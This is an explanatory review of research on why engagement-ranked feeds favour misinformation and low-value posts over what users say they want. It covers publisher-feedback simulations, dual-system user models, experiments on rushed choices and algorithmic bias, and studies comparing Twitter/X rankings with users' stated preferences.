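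Stewart and colleagues simulated 100 million randomly chosen publisher strategies to find out which do best against inattentive readers. They called a misinformation strategy successful if most of its stories were false and its engagement per false story was in the top 10%. Readers engaged with 65% of the false stories from successful strategies and 33% of the true ones, and all of these strategies published a larger share of false stories as engagement rose.

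Selecting strategies for high engagement with false stories favours this result. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy and engagement were unrelated when publishers ignored past engagement. Across all the strategies with feedback, successful or not, true stories got slightly more engagement. The reversal therefore requires both a particular kind of publisher and a particular kind of reader.

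### Responding to individual readers

The gap also depends on the publisher being able to respond to a particular reader, or to readers whose engagement rises and falls together. Suppose the publisher in the example sends the same stories to thousands of independent readers, half of whom are in a quiet period at any moment and half in a busy one. Average engagement stays at 50%, so the false share stays at 50% too. Each reader sees the same mix in quiet and busy periods, so the gap disappears. The gap also shrank to nothing in Stewart and colleagues' simulations as the number of independent readers grew.

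MIT Sloan's announcement of the research, *How news producers can drive consumers toward misinformation* (2024), describes targeting and inattention as central features of social media. That is true of platforms, but an outlet usually publishes the same articles for everyone. The publisher in the game therefore resembles a personalised feed more than a newsroom, and Stewart and colleagues allow it to be a platform.

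A platform could promote misinformation without preferring it to the truth. Stewart and colleagues also simulated publishers that benefited equally from engagement with true and false stories. Some of these publishers wrongly assumed that readers liked false stories, so they ran more of them whenever engagement rose. False stories then got more engagement, which seemed to confirm the assumption. Publishers that assumed nothing, or assumed that readers preferred the truth, got more engagement with true stories. The mistaken belief was self-sustaining only when readers paid little attention to either accuracy or their own scores.

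This is partly reassuring for engagement-based ranking. If readers prefer true stories, a system that tries different mixes of stories without prior assumptions should detect that preference. But a system trained on years of clicks starts with assumptions, because earlier decisions about what to show influenced those clicks.

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, reach a bleaker result without any feedback of this kind. In their model, publishers earn the same amount per view whatever they produce, and good content costs more to make. Every reader values good items more than bad ones, but has time for only a fraction $\sigma$ of the $m$ items available. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to attention to scores.) A reader can either spend effort $c_A$ to seek out the good items or take whatever comes.

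Being selective helps a reader most when there are just enough good items to fill the reader's time. With 20 items, 10 of them good, and time for 10, a selective reader sees 10 good items and a passive one sees 5 on average. If a good item is worth 1 more than a bad one, the selective reader gains 5. In general, the largest possible gain from being selective is $m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L)$, where $b_H$ and $b_L$ are the values of good and bad items. When $c_A$ exceeds this amount, readers stop selecting, publishers stop paying for quality, and eventually all the content is bad.

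Engagement records from that market would show people reading only poor content, although all of them would have preferred something better. Higher pay per view would not prevent the collapse, because the condition for it involves only the readers' effort and benefits. Better labels or search tools could prevent it by making good items easier to find. The model is very simple, and its assumption that passive readers sample at random matters a good deal here, because it means they don't click more on good items even when one is in front of them.

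### Readers' answers and Facebook engagement

Stewart and colleagues tested whether people who use misinformation sites prefer false stories. They surveyed 511 American adults, 124 of whom regularly used at least one such site, and 119 Twitter users recruited through advertisements aimed at people who had shared links to misinformation sites. Participants saw true and false headlines laid out as Facebook posts and rated, on seven-point scales, whether they thought each one was true and whether they would click on it or share it.

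All the groups preferred headlines they thought were accurate. When a Twitter participant rated a headline one standard deviation more accurate, their willingness to click was about 0.49 standard deviations higher and their willingness to share 0.64 higher. In the general sample, the relationship was about as strong among people who used misinformation sites as among those who didn't. Participants also preferred headlines that professional fact-checkers rated as more accurate.

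Asking people whether a headline is true may make them think about truth just before they say whether they would share it. Stewart and colleagues therefore surveyed another 516 people without the accuracy question, using the average accuracy ratings from the earlier survey instead. Among users of misinformation sites, the relationship was still positive but fell to about 0.05. They attribute the drop to the cruder measure, since other people's average rating is a poor guide to what one person believes. This probably explains much of the drop, because the relationship was much stronger once they averaged the answers for each headline. But the accuracy question could also have strengthened the original result.

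The surveys also left out many inattentive people, whom the model depends on. Of the 206 Twitter users who started, 87 failed an attention check and were not counted. The general survey dropped another 188 people for the same reason, so its results show what attentive people say they want.

To study engagement, Stewart and colleagues took the 25 most recent stories from each of 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation sites. A separate group of 1,000 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, giving 20,000 ratings for 1,000 headlines. The researchers compared these ratings with the likes, comments and shares each story had received on Facebook.

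Stories that seemed more accurate got more engagement on mainstream sites (average correlation 0.13) and less on misinformation sites (average correlation −0.11). Both correlations are statistically significant but small. On misinformation sites, perceived accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation in engagement among a site's stories, whereas the successful misinformation strategies in the simulations got twice as much engagement per false story as per true one.

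Stewart and colleagues reason that if readers preferred accurate stories and paid attention, accurate stories would do better on both kinds of site. If readers preferred inaccurate stories, the surveys would have shown it. The remaining explanation is that readers want accuracy but their engagement follows the publisher's strategy. This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on whether the list of explanations is complete.

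One overlooked explanation is that people want different things from different outlets. The survey headlines came from many sources, and participants could see the source of each. Someone may prefer accurate headlines across that range and still visit a particular site for its most outrageous stories. To rule this out, the surveys would need to ask people to choose among stories from a single misinformation site.

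The people who rated the headlines also weren't the people who engaged with them. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans gave similar results, but a site's regular followers may believe stories that most members of either party find implausible. Those followers would then be engaging with news they believe is accurate, without any manipulation by the publisher.

The Facebook data also contain no direct test of feedback. *Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media* reports that media organisations watch their social media results increasingly closely and that this affects editorial decisions. But an editor who orders more stories on a popular topic is not necessarily increasing the share that are false. Twenty-five stories also cover little time. If a site publishes that many in a day, its audience's habits could hardly have changed from quiet to busy within the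 sample, so the pattern would have to come from showing different stories to different readers. Records of which stories each reader saw, and in what order, could settle this. If false stories still did better with the same reader in the same week, the process in the worked example could not be the cause.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that unusually high engagement with implausible stories could help identify outlets trying to spread misinformation. An investigator would need about 650 stories from a single outlet to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.11. Even then, the outlet's audience might simply like such stories.

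The size of that audience effect is an open question. Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2025), in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, start from the opposite assumption, that false stories attract extra attention in themselves but reduce the outlet's credibility. In their model, competition leads each side to publish more misinformation when the other does. The model also reproduces the tendency of highly partisan outlets to be less credible. Stewart and colleagues showed that false stories can get more engagement without any special appeal, but they didn't rule out such an appeal, and they say that novelty may contribute.

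Their model also concerns true and false stories from the same publisher, while much of the evidence on news quality compares outlets. Mosleh and colleagues, for example, found that links to lower-quality sites got 7% more engagement. The model could apply to this finding if the people posting the links act like its publishers and share worse sources when their followers are most responsive. Nobody has tested whether ordinary users do this.

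### Accuracy and political agreement

Readers may also want news that agrees with them. They often read outlets that share their politics, but this may be because they believe those outlets are more accurate. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) reports two experiments designed to separate these motives, with about 5,000 people who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020.

The experiments used real articles from the *Boston Herald*, a newspaper most participants had no strong opinion about. In one experiment, participants learned that the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a Democratic minimum wage bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cut employment by 1.4 million jobs. Half then learned that the *Herald* had reported both figures. The other half learned that it had reported the job losses but not the fall in poverty, which made it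 look biased to the right. Both statements were true because the paper had published two articles about the bill.

The other experiment used a Republican healthcare plan, and the one-sided article made the *Herald* look biased to the left. In both experiments, participants could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the paper's top stories on economic policy. Signing up was a small but real commitment, since the newsletter arrived every week for a month.

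The table compares people who learned of one-sided reporting with those who learned of balanced reporting. An asterisk marks changes in sign-ups that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Voters | Apparent bias | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups after balanced reporting | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6* |
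| Biden | Left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2* |

Both groups mainly penalised bias against their own side. The Biden voters provide the clearest evidence that agreement matters in itself. They thought the newsletter much less accurate whichever way it leaned, but their sign-ups fell more than three times as much when it leaned right than when it leaned left. The Trump voters' behaviour is harder to interpret because they hardly lowered their opinion of the paper's accuracy when it leaned right. They may have kept signing up because they didn't think much was wrong with it.

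Chopra and colleagues allowed for these differences in belief by fitting a model in which the newsletter's appeal depends on how accurate a person thinks it is and how far it leans toward their side politically. Perceived accuracy received 41% of the weight and political agreement 59%, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with equal weights. Among Biden voters without a college degree, nearly all of the weight was on agreement.

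These experiments tested one-sided reporting of true figures, not false stories, and they differed in policy as well as in the direction of bias. Readers might accept the omission of a statistic but object to a made-up one. Even so, the results suggest a simpler reason why implausible stories do well on misinformation sites. If those stories also flatter the audience's politics the most, readers could care about accuracy, as Stewart and colleagues' participants said they did, and still engage with false stories because they also want news that agrees with their views. Their engagement would then reflect a real preference for agreement rather than a preference for falsehood.

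People seem reluctant to say that they chose a news source because it agrees with them. Chopra and colleagues asked participants to explain their decision in their own words. About 17% of subscribers who had learned that the reporting was balanced mentioned the lack of bias, compared with about 6% of those who had learned that it was one-sided. Most of the others in this second group gave generic reasons and didn't say they liked the slant. A survey that asks people what they want from the news will therefore tend to record the wish for accuracy and miss the wish for agreement, even when both affect which outlets they choose.

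## Models of users whose clicks conflict with their considered wishes

A reader who wants both accuracy and political agreement may want the same things when clicking as when answering a survey, even if they admit to wanting only one. Other models assume a user who clicks on impulse and later wishes they hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely tries to please such a user but sees only how long they stay. The platform can make each visit worth less to the user even as measured engagement rises.

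### A user with two ways of deciding

In the model, the user scrolls through a stream of posts. An impulsive part of the user, called system 1, reacts only to the post on the screen. A reflective part, system 2, weighs the value of the whole visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of a post to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
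- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one post takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each post, that system 2 wants another.
- $p$ is the probability that a post appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop. The paper's name for this is "moreishness", as with potato chips.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ posts on average and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when a post fails to tempt them. This adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ posts, which bring no value and cost $W$ each in lost time. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and its expected value to the user, $S$, are therefore

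$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if $S$ would be negative. Combining the two equations gives

$$S=\frac{\bar v}{1-q}-W\,T.$$

The first term is the value of the posts the user wanted, and the second is the value of the time they gave up to view all the posts. A change that lengthens visits makes the user worse off whenever it raises the first term by less than the second. If only $p$ rises, the first term stays the same, so each extra post makes the user worse off by $W$. If only $q$ rises, each extra post is worth $\bar v-W$ to them.

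A platform can't tell these cases apart by timing visits. Swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ changes neither $T$ nor the probability of any visit length. With $W=1$, a visit is worth 4.75 when $q=0.8$, $p=0.2$ and $\bar v=2$, but only 1 when $q=0.2$, $p=0.8$ and $\bar v=5$. Visits average 5.25 posts in both cases.

### Mixing news reports with gossip

If a platform picks each post at random from two sources, the feed's $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$ are the weighted averages of the two sources' values. Suppose news reports have $p=0.2$ and $\bar v=2$, while gossip posts have $p=0.8$ and $\bar v=1.6$. Both have $q=0.8$, and $W=1$.

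| Share of gossip | Posts per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 6.86 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 7.85 | 0.35 |
| 93% | 8.13 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tries a feed that is half gossip will see visits lengthen by 14% and will probably keep the change, although the value of a visit to the user has fallen by 37%. Further tests will push the share of gossip up to about 93%, where a visit is worth almost nothing. With slightly more gossip, the value turns negative and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey", and it would baffle a platform that had seen only rising engagement.

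Tempting posts aren't always bad for the user. If each gossip post were worth 3 instead of 1.6, the half-and-half feed would raise the value of a visit from 4.75 to 6.5. The platform would still see visits of six posts, because $T$ doesn't depend on $\bar v$.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, then either it is more moreish or it holds system 2's interest for longer while offering less per post. The second case can arise even for a user with perfect self-control. Suppose the user's time is worth 1 per video. A tutorial of ten videos worth 1.2 each gives a net gain of 2, and a tutorial of four videos worth 2 each gives a net gain of 4, yet the longer one gets more engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also separates engagement from utility for a user who always picks the best item on offer. A gap between engagement and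 value therefore does not by itself show that users are acting on impulse.

The model is about how long people stay, whereas the gap in news quality is about which sources they choose. The model does not represent reliability, so applying it to news requires a further assumption, for example that posts from unreliable outlets are more tempting or less valuable. That may often be true, but a gripping investigation can be tempting too. The model also treats every post after system 2 loses interest as worthless, although a tired person may still mildly enjoy those posts.

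An extension in the same paper more closely resembles choosing among headlines. The user looks over several options in random order and takes the first one that tempts them. If none does, system 2 picks the best option or leaves. If each option has a 10% chance of tempting the user, a list of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one that does. A longer list therefore offers better options but makes the user less likely to choose carefully.

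### From behaviour to states of mind

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a more general version of the platform's difficulty. They distinguish predicting what someone will do from working out the preference or judgement behind it, which they call an inversion problem. They compare it to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return to a submarine when the commander wants to know how far away an object is. Converting time into distance requires a physical model of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Converting clicks into preferences likewise requires a psychological model, but most platforms treat clicks as if they were preferences.

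More data won't fix this. Their example is a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. An owner who can't resist Doritos, and therefore keeps only small bags in the house, soon finds large ones on the shelf. A longer record would help the pantry predict how much the owner eats, but it would never show that the owner wishes they ate less. Choosing better weights for likes, replies and shares, as X does when it revises its formula, doesn't help either if none of these actions measures what the user wanted.

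The same problem affects algorithms trained on expert judgements. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained to predict their diagnoses will also learn the errors they make when tired, and its developers can't correct for this unless someone recorded how long each radiologist had been working.

Inferring what people want from what they do can be useful even when the inference is imperfect. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how much more often people click on search results merely because they are near the top, and search engines could then correct for position without a full theory of the searcher's thinking. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also suggest comparing actions that take different amounts of thought. If a type of post gets many clicks but few people read it to the end, the clicks are probably a poor guide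 to what people want. This comparison depends on knowing which actions are deliberate. They suggest that commenting may be more deliberate than clicking, but people can post an angry reply with little reflection.

Changing the options on offer is another way to look for deliberation. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a person deliberates with probability $\alpha$ and picks the option they like best. Otherwise they pick at random, in proportion to the pull $w$ that each option has on their impulses. The probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $M$ is

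$$\rho(x,M)=(1-\alpha)\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in M}w(y)}+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[x\text{ is the best in }M].$$

Suppose a reader with $\alpha=0.4$ prefers a local newspaper to a conspiracy site, but both have the same pull. They will choose the newspaper 70% of the time. If we add a national newspaper that they like even better and that has the same pull, they will choose the local paper and the conspiracy site 20% of the time each. A reader who acted purely on impulse, with a pull of 7 to 3 in the local paper's favour, would keep choosing the two in that ratio whatever else was available. The shift in the ratio is therefore a sign of deliberation, but not proof, because it would also happen if the reader treated the two newspapers as substitutes.

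### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

If impulses distort clicks, an algorithm trained on hurried choices should be more distorted than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying a bias many people would disown, the tendency to favour others of their own race or gender.

The researchers asked people to choose four films from a list of recommendations and promised them a link to watch one of them. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly attached recommenders' names that signalled race and gender. In the rushed condition, they gave participants five minutes, told them this was not much time and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the other participants 15 minutes, told them this was plenty and showed them a clock that counted in minutes.

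Agan and colleagues ran the experiment with 981 people and again with 753 white men. They then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same users, whose choices they had left out of the training data. The table shows how much people and algorithms favoured recommendations from the participant's own group.

| | People's choices, unrushed | People's choices, rushed | Algorithm's ranking, unrushed | Algorithm's ranking, rushed |
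|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points | About 1 place higher | 2.7 places higher |
| Experiment 2 | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points | 1.9 places higher | 3.3 places higher |

In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased. The evidence that rushing made the participants themselves more biased is weaker. In the first experiment, only rushed participants showed a clearly significant bias, but the difference between the two conditions was 1.7 points and, judging by the reported significance levels, could easily be due to chance. In the second, neither group showed a significant bias, and the rushed group was slightly less biased than the other.

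Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can show a bias too small to detect in the choices it learned from. The algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and then ranks the results. When many films have nearly the same predicted chance of selection, a tiny penalty can move one of them down several places. The same process could also let a chance pattern in the training data move every ranking the algorithm makes in the same direction. With only one algorithm per condition, the second experiment gives limited evidence that hurry caused the difference.

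Time pressure might also affect choices by limiting information rather than by releasing impulses. One participant said the timer ran too fast for them to read any of the recommendations. Someone who hasn't read the reviews has little to go on except the title and the name.

In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two larger experiments with 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute time limit and the other with a one-minute limit. According to the registration, each experiment could reliably detect a difference between conditions of 2.1 percentage points or more. A true difference of 1.7 points, as in the original sample, could therefore go undetected again, unless the one-minute limit produces a stronger effect.

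Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook by interviewing 662 American users over Zoom. They recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and asked how much the user wanted to see each post from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Posts by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of other races. An audit of 200 users in India found a similar advantage of 1.11 places for posts by people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim.

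They compared this with People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, because people say they think harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. Among the 436 Americans whose suggestions they recorded, own-race suggestions had no detectable ranking advantage, and the data rule out an advantage larger than about 0.19 places. This fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The questions also differed, because for suggested friends the interviewers asked how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted to connect.

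Data on 104 of the American users showed a gap similar to the one in news. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the ten that Facebook showed first and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. Engagement favoured the user's own group more than stated preferences did, and Facebook's ranking fell in between. But people often like a friend's post as a courtesy. If users' closest friends tend to share their race, some of this difference reflects friendship rather than a prejudice that users would reject on reflection.

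None of this evidence concerns the reliability of news. Researchers could run an equivalent test by having people pick stories from outlets with known reliability scores, with and without time pressure, and then comparing algorithms trained on each set of choices.

### The case for considered wishes

Philosophers have a long-standing argument that careful choices should count for more than hurried ones, which wouldn't follow merely from the two being different. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to open another celebrity story, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want it. He argued that people's will is their own when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and that they are estranged from themselves when they act against those desires, like an addict who has tried to quit.

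In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that living authentically partly means bringing one's actions into line with what one endorses, and that ranking feeds by behavioural signals frustrates this because those signals give little information about what users endorse. For example, a person who regrets an hour of scrolling will be shown more of the same the next day.

Regret and self-control are evidence that the conflict is real. People who are happy with how many Doritos they eat don't hide them from themselves, and some users add break reminders to their own feeds. These steps are stronger evidence than a survey answer because the user gives something up. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results cast doubt on time spent as a measure of value, though they concern social media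 as a whole, not the quality of the news on it.

Another argument for using stated preferences holds even if considered wishes are no truer than impulses. People who tell a platform which outlets they want know that they have given an instruction and can later change it, whereas people who like a post may not realize that this affects what they will be shown later. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study discovered this effect after liking one conspiracy post.

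### The case against them

Economists call statements that have no consequences for the speaker "cheap talk", and answers given in hypothetical coins are an example. The wish to look good makes such answers even less reliable. Agan and colleagues could reduce this problem because their participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it. Researchers who study news sources have a harder time hiding which answers look respectable.

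A sincere wish can also be a poor guide to ranking if the user will never act on it. Someone may want to become a reader of long investigations and still leave them unopened every evening for a year. A feed full of those articles would match the wish but leave the user uninformed, and at some point clicks are better evidence of what would be useful.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. An experienced reader may scroll past a dubious site at once without being able to say what gave it away. Careful choices can also be prejudiced, just as hasty ones can.

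One of Brown's examples shows how difficult it can be to tell which desire is a person's own. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents realises that she would rather be a painter. Before then, she might have told a survey that she wanted legal news but spent her evenings clicking on videos about painting. Her clicks would have been closer than her survey answer to the life she came to endorse.

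These models also risk paternalism. Somebody has to decide that users' considered wishes should take priority over their clicks, and a designer who thinks people ought to read better news has an obvious reason to decide that way. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) notes that leaving people's choices alone respects revealed preference but does little about their mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction assumes that the same behaviour is good for all. It proposes algorithms that help each person approach "reflective equilibrium", the choice they would make if they applied their most considered judgement to all the information available at the time. This would respect differences between people better than a single nudge. But an algorithm that helps someone reflect also influences what they conclude, and nobody has an independent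 record of that person's reflective equilibrium to compare with the result.

### Preferences that the question creates

The researchers who favour considered choices don't claim that a user has one true preference that only needs to be found, although both sides of this dispute can give that impression. Agan and colleagues call deliberate decisions "preferences" for convenience and say there is no definitive way to know anyone's true preferences.

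Brown cites psychological research by Paul Slovic suggesting that people form some preferences only when someone asks about them. The lawyer may have formed her wish to paint when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. Similarly, few people already know what share of their news should come from investigative outlets. Dividing ten coins makes them come up with an answer. A different set of options might have led to a different answer, and there would be no earlier preference to show which was right.

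A constructed preference needn't be arbitrary. Brown argues that people construct good preferences by learning about themselves, including from what others recommend to them. An answer deserves more weight if the person gives it again a month later, keeps to it when the options change and is content after living with the result. A single survey or click can't show any of this. These tests are a reason to rely on standing instructions that users can try out and revise, rather than on one-off statements of an ideal.

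### Separating impulse from inertia and deception

Reader A in the earlier table, who clicked on everything but gave most of the coins to reliable outlets, needs none of the explanations in this section. For readers who really do choose sources they would reject on reflection, impulse competes with the inertia that Braghieri and colleagues studied and with publishers that adjust their output to engagement, as in Stewart and colleagues' model. Each explanation predicts a response to a different change:

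| Change | If impulse is the cause | If inertia is the cause | If responsive publishers are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers choose tomorrow's stories today, from a fixed list | They choose more reliable stories than they would on the spot | Little difference from choosing on the spot | Little difference from choosing on the spot |
| Readers get a prompt and a button to change the outlets they follow | Some add tempting, unreliable outlets | They move toward the mix they asked for | Little effect on which stories they click |
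| Researchers fix the mix of true and false stories, whatever the reader does | False stories keep their advantage | Old follows stay in place | False stories lose their advantage |

The advance choice would be most informative if readers could change their minds the next day. If impulse caused the changes, readers would mostly swap reliable stories for unreliable ones, whereas a change of mood would produce swaps in both directions. Readers would have to receive the stories they chose, so that the advance choice had real consequences.

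The experiment by Braghieri and colleagues resembled the change in the middle row and gave the result that inertia predicts, but its menu left out the least reliable outlets. Repeating it with a few of those outlets on the menu would show whether making choices easier helps people follow their considered wishes or just helps them act on impulse.

Platforms could also look for signs of impulsive use in their own data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the feed, since users who leave as soon as a break appears had probably lost interest earlier. A platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. Among long visits, satisfaction should rise with length if $q$ is greater than $p$ and fall if $p$ is greater than $q$. The survey would therefore distinguish the two feeds that looked identical when the platform only timed visits. A change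 that lengthens visits but leads fewer people to come is another warning sign.

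## Experiments with feeds that do not rank by engagement alone

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, users should report being little worse off with a feed that relies on it less. Researchers have tested this by re-ranking, hiding or adding posts on Twitter, Bluesky, Facebook and other platforms. The alternative feeds were generally less hostile, and users reported being slightly worse off in some experiments and slightly better off in others. Hardly any of the researchers measured source quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about the gap between engagement and stated preferences in news.

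### Twitter's ranking and users' own answers

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, while an overlay hid them from the participant. At the same time, the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, the two sets had between two and three tweets in common.

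Participants then rated all the tweets in a shuffled order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side and how it affected their view of each side. The researchers measured stated preferences by asking, for each tweet, whether participants wanted to be shown tweets like it. Participants could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no". People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 completed surveys.

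The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. All the differences are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
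| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here is the typical spread between participants' averages, which vary less than single tweets do, so the effects look larger than they would if we compared single tweets. Average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means "not at all" and 1 means "slightly", so it was low in both timelines.

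The bottom row is the main evidence of a gap. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement timeline and 0.52 in the chronological one. The difference is about the same as six in every hundred political tweets going from "yes" to "indifferent". Users still wanted far more of the political tweets Twitter selected than they rejected, but they would have been slightly happier with the latest ones from accounts they followed. For tweets of all kinds, however, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection.

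Milli and colleagues did not record what participants clicked on. They treat Twitter's ranking as a guide to revealed preferences because it optimises for engagement, and in the company's own tests people had spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological timeline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also found more engagement when they switched users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one in a seven-week experiment in 2023. Milli and colleagues therefore measured the gap between a platform's ranking and its users' answers, whereas Kim and colleagues compared people's answers with their own engagement.

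The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and each of the study's own surveys captured a single moment. If years of engagement-based ranking had led people to post angrier tweets, those tweets would also appear in the chronological timeline, so the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect.

### Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference

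Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on the participants' answers would look like. They pooled each person's two sets of tweets and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. For example, a user who rated 18 tweets and answered "yes" to 12, "indifferent" to 3 and "no" to 3 would have an average score of 0.5, close to the real average. Their feed would be ten tweets chosen at random from the twelve that got a "yes". This kind of ranking screens out unwanted tweets but, unlike coins, can't distinguish tweets the user would love from those they would merely accept.

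Tweets in the re-ranked feed were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement timeline, and happier. Some of this difference was almost inevitable, because participants rated both how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, and people presumably say "no" to tweets that upset them. The feed was also ranked using participants' own answers about the tweets in it. A platform would have to predict most of those answers from a small number of surveys, so its feed would match users' wishes less closely.

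The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The re-ranked feed also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in Twitter's engagement timeline, compared with 11% in the chronological one. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore give people a calmer feed, with the drawback that it agrees with them more.

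This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where engagement favoured people of the user's own race more than stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, so reflection doesn't remove it. Chopra and colleagues' newsletter experiments support this, since readers seemed to want agreement but seldom gave it as a reason. People who rate tweets one at a time can act on the same preference without having to admit to it.

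The feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants built by hand hint at the opposite, because they mixed the two sides about as evenly as the engagement-ordered feed did. The choice of posts may explain part of this difference. About half of the tweets that Milli and colleagues re-ranked came from Twitter's own selection, which favoured hostile ones. A user who rejected every opposing tweet in that pool might have accepted a civil one. Showing the same users both civil and hostile posts from their political opponents would separate the effect of tone from that of politics.

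Milli and colleagues also tested a version of the re-ranking that broke ties in score by putting tweets without hostility toward the author's opponents first. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Suppose 3 of the 12 tweets our user wanted were hostile. A random choice of ten would include 2.5 hostile tweets on average, but the new rule would include only one. The user said "yes" to all 12, so by this measure they are no worse off under the new rule.

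### Likes, reposts and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined different kinds of engagement to explain why a system that learns from users' actions would show them things they don't especially want. In September and October 2024, they studied 715 American X users, chosen to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

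Researchers asked participants about 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and societal security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They estimated that posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed if they expressed tradition, societal security or conformity to rules, and less likely if they expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

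To see whether this suited the users, the researchers compared rankings of the 19 values. Rank correlations run from −1, for reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with participants' own values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their priorities. The next table gives the correlations for what the algorithm amplified and for participants' own actions.

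| Compared with participants' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified in the "For You" feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, often reply in order to argue, and that X then treats those replies as a sign that they want more such posts. Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the results when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The results for likes and reposts point the other way, and those for replies are close to zero.

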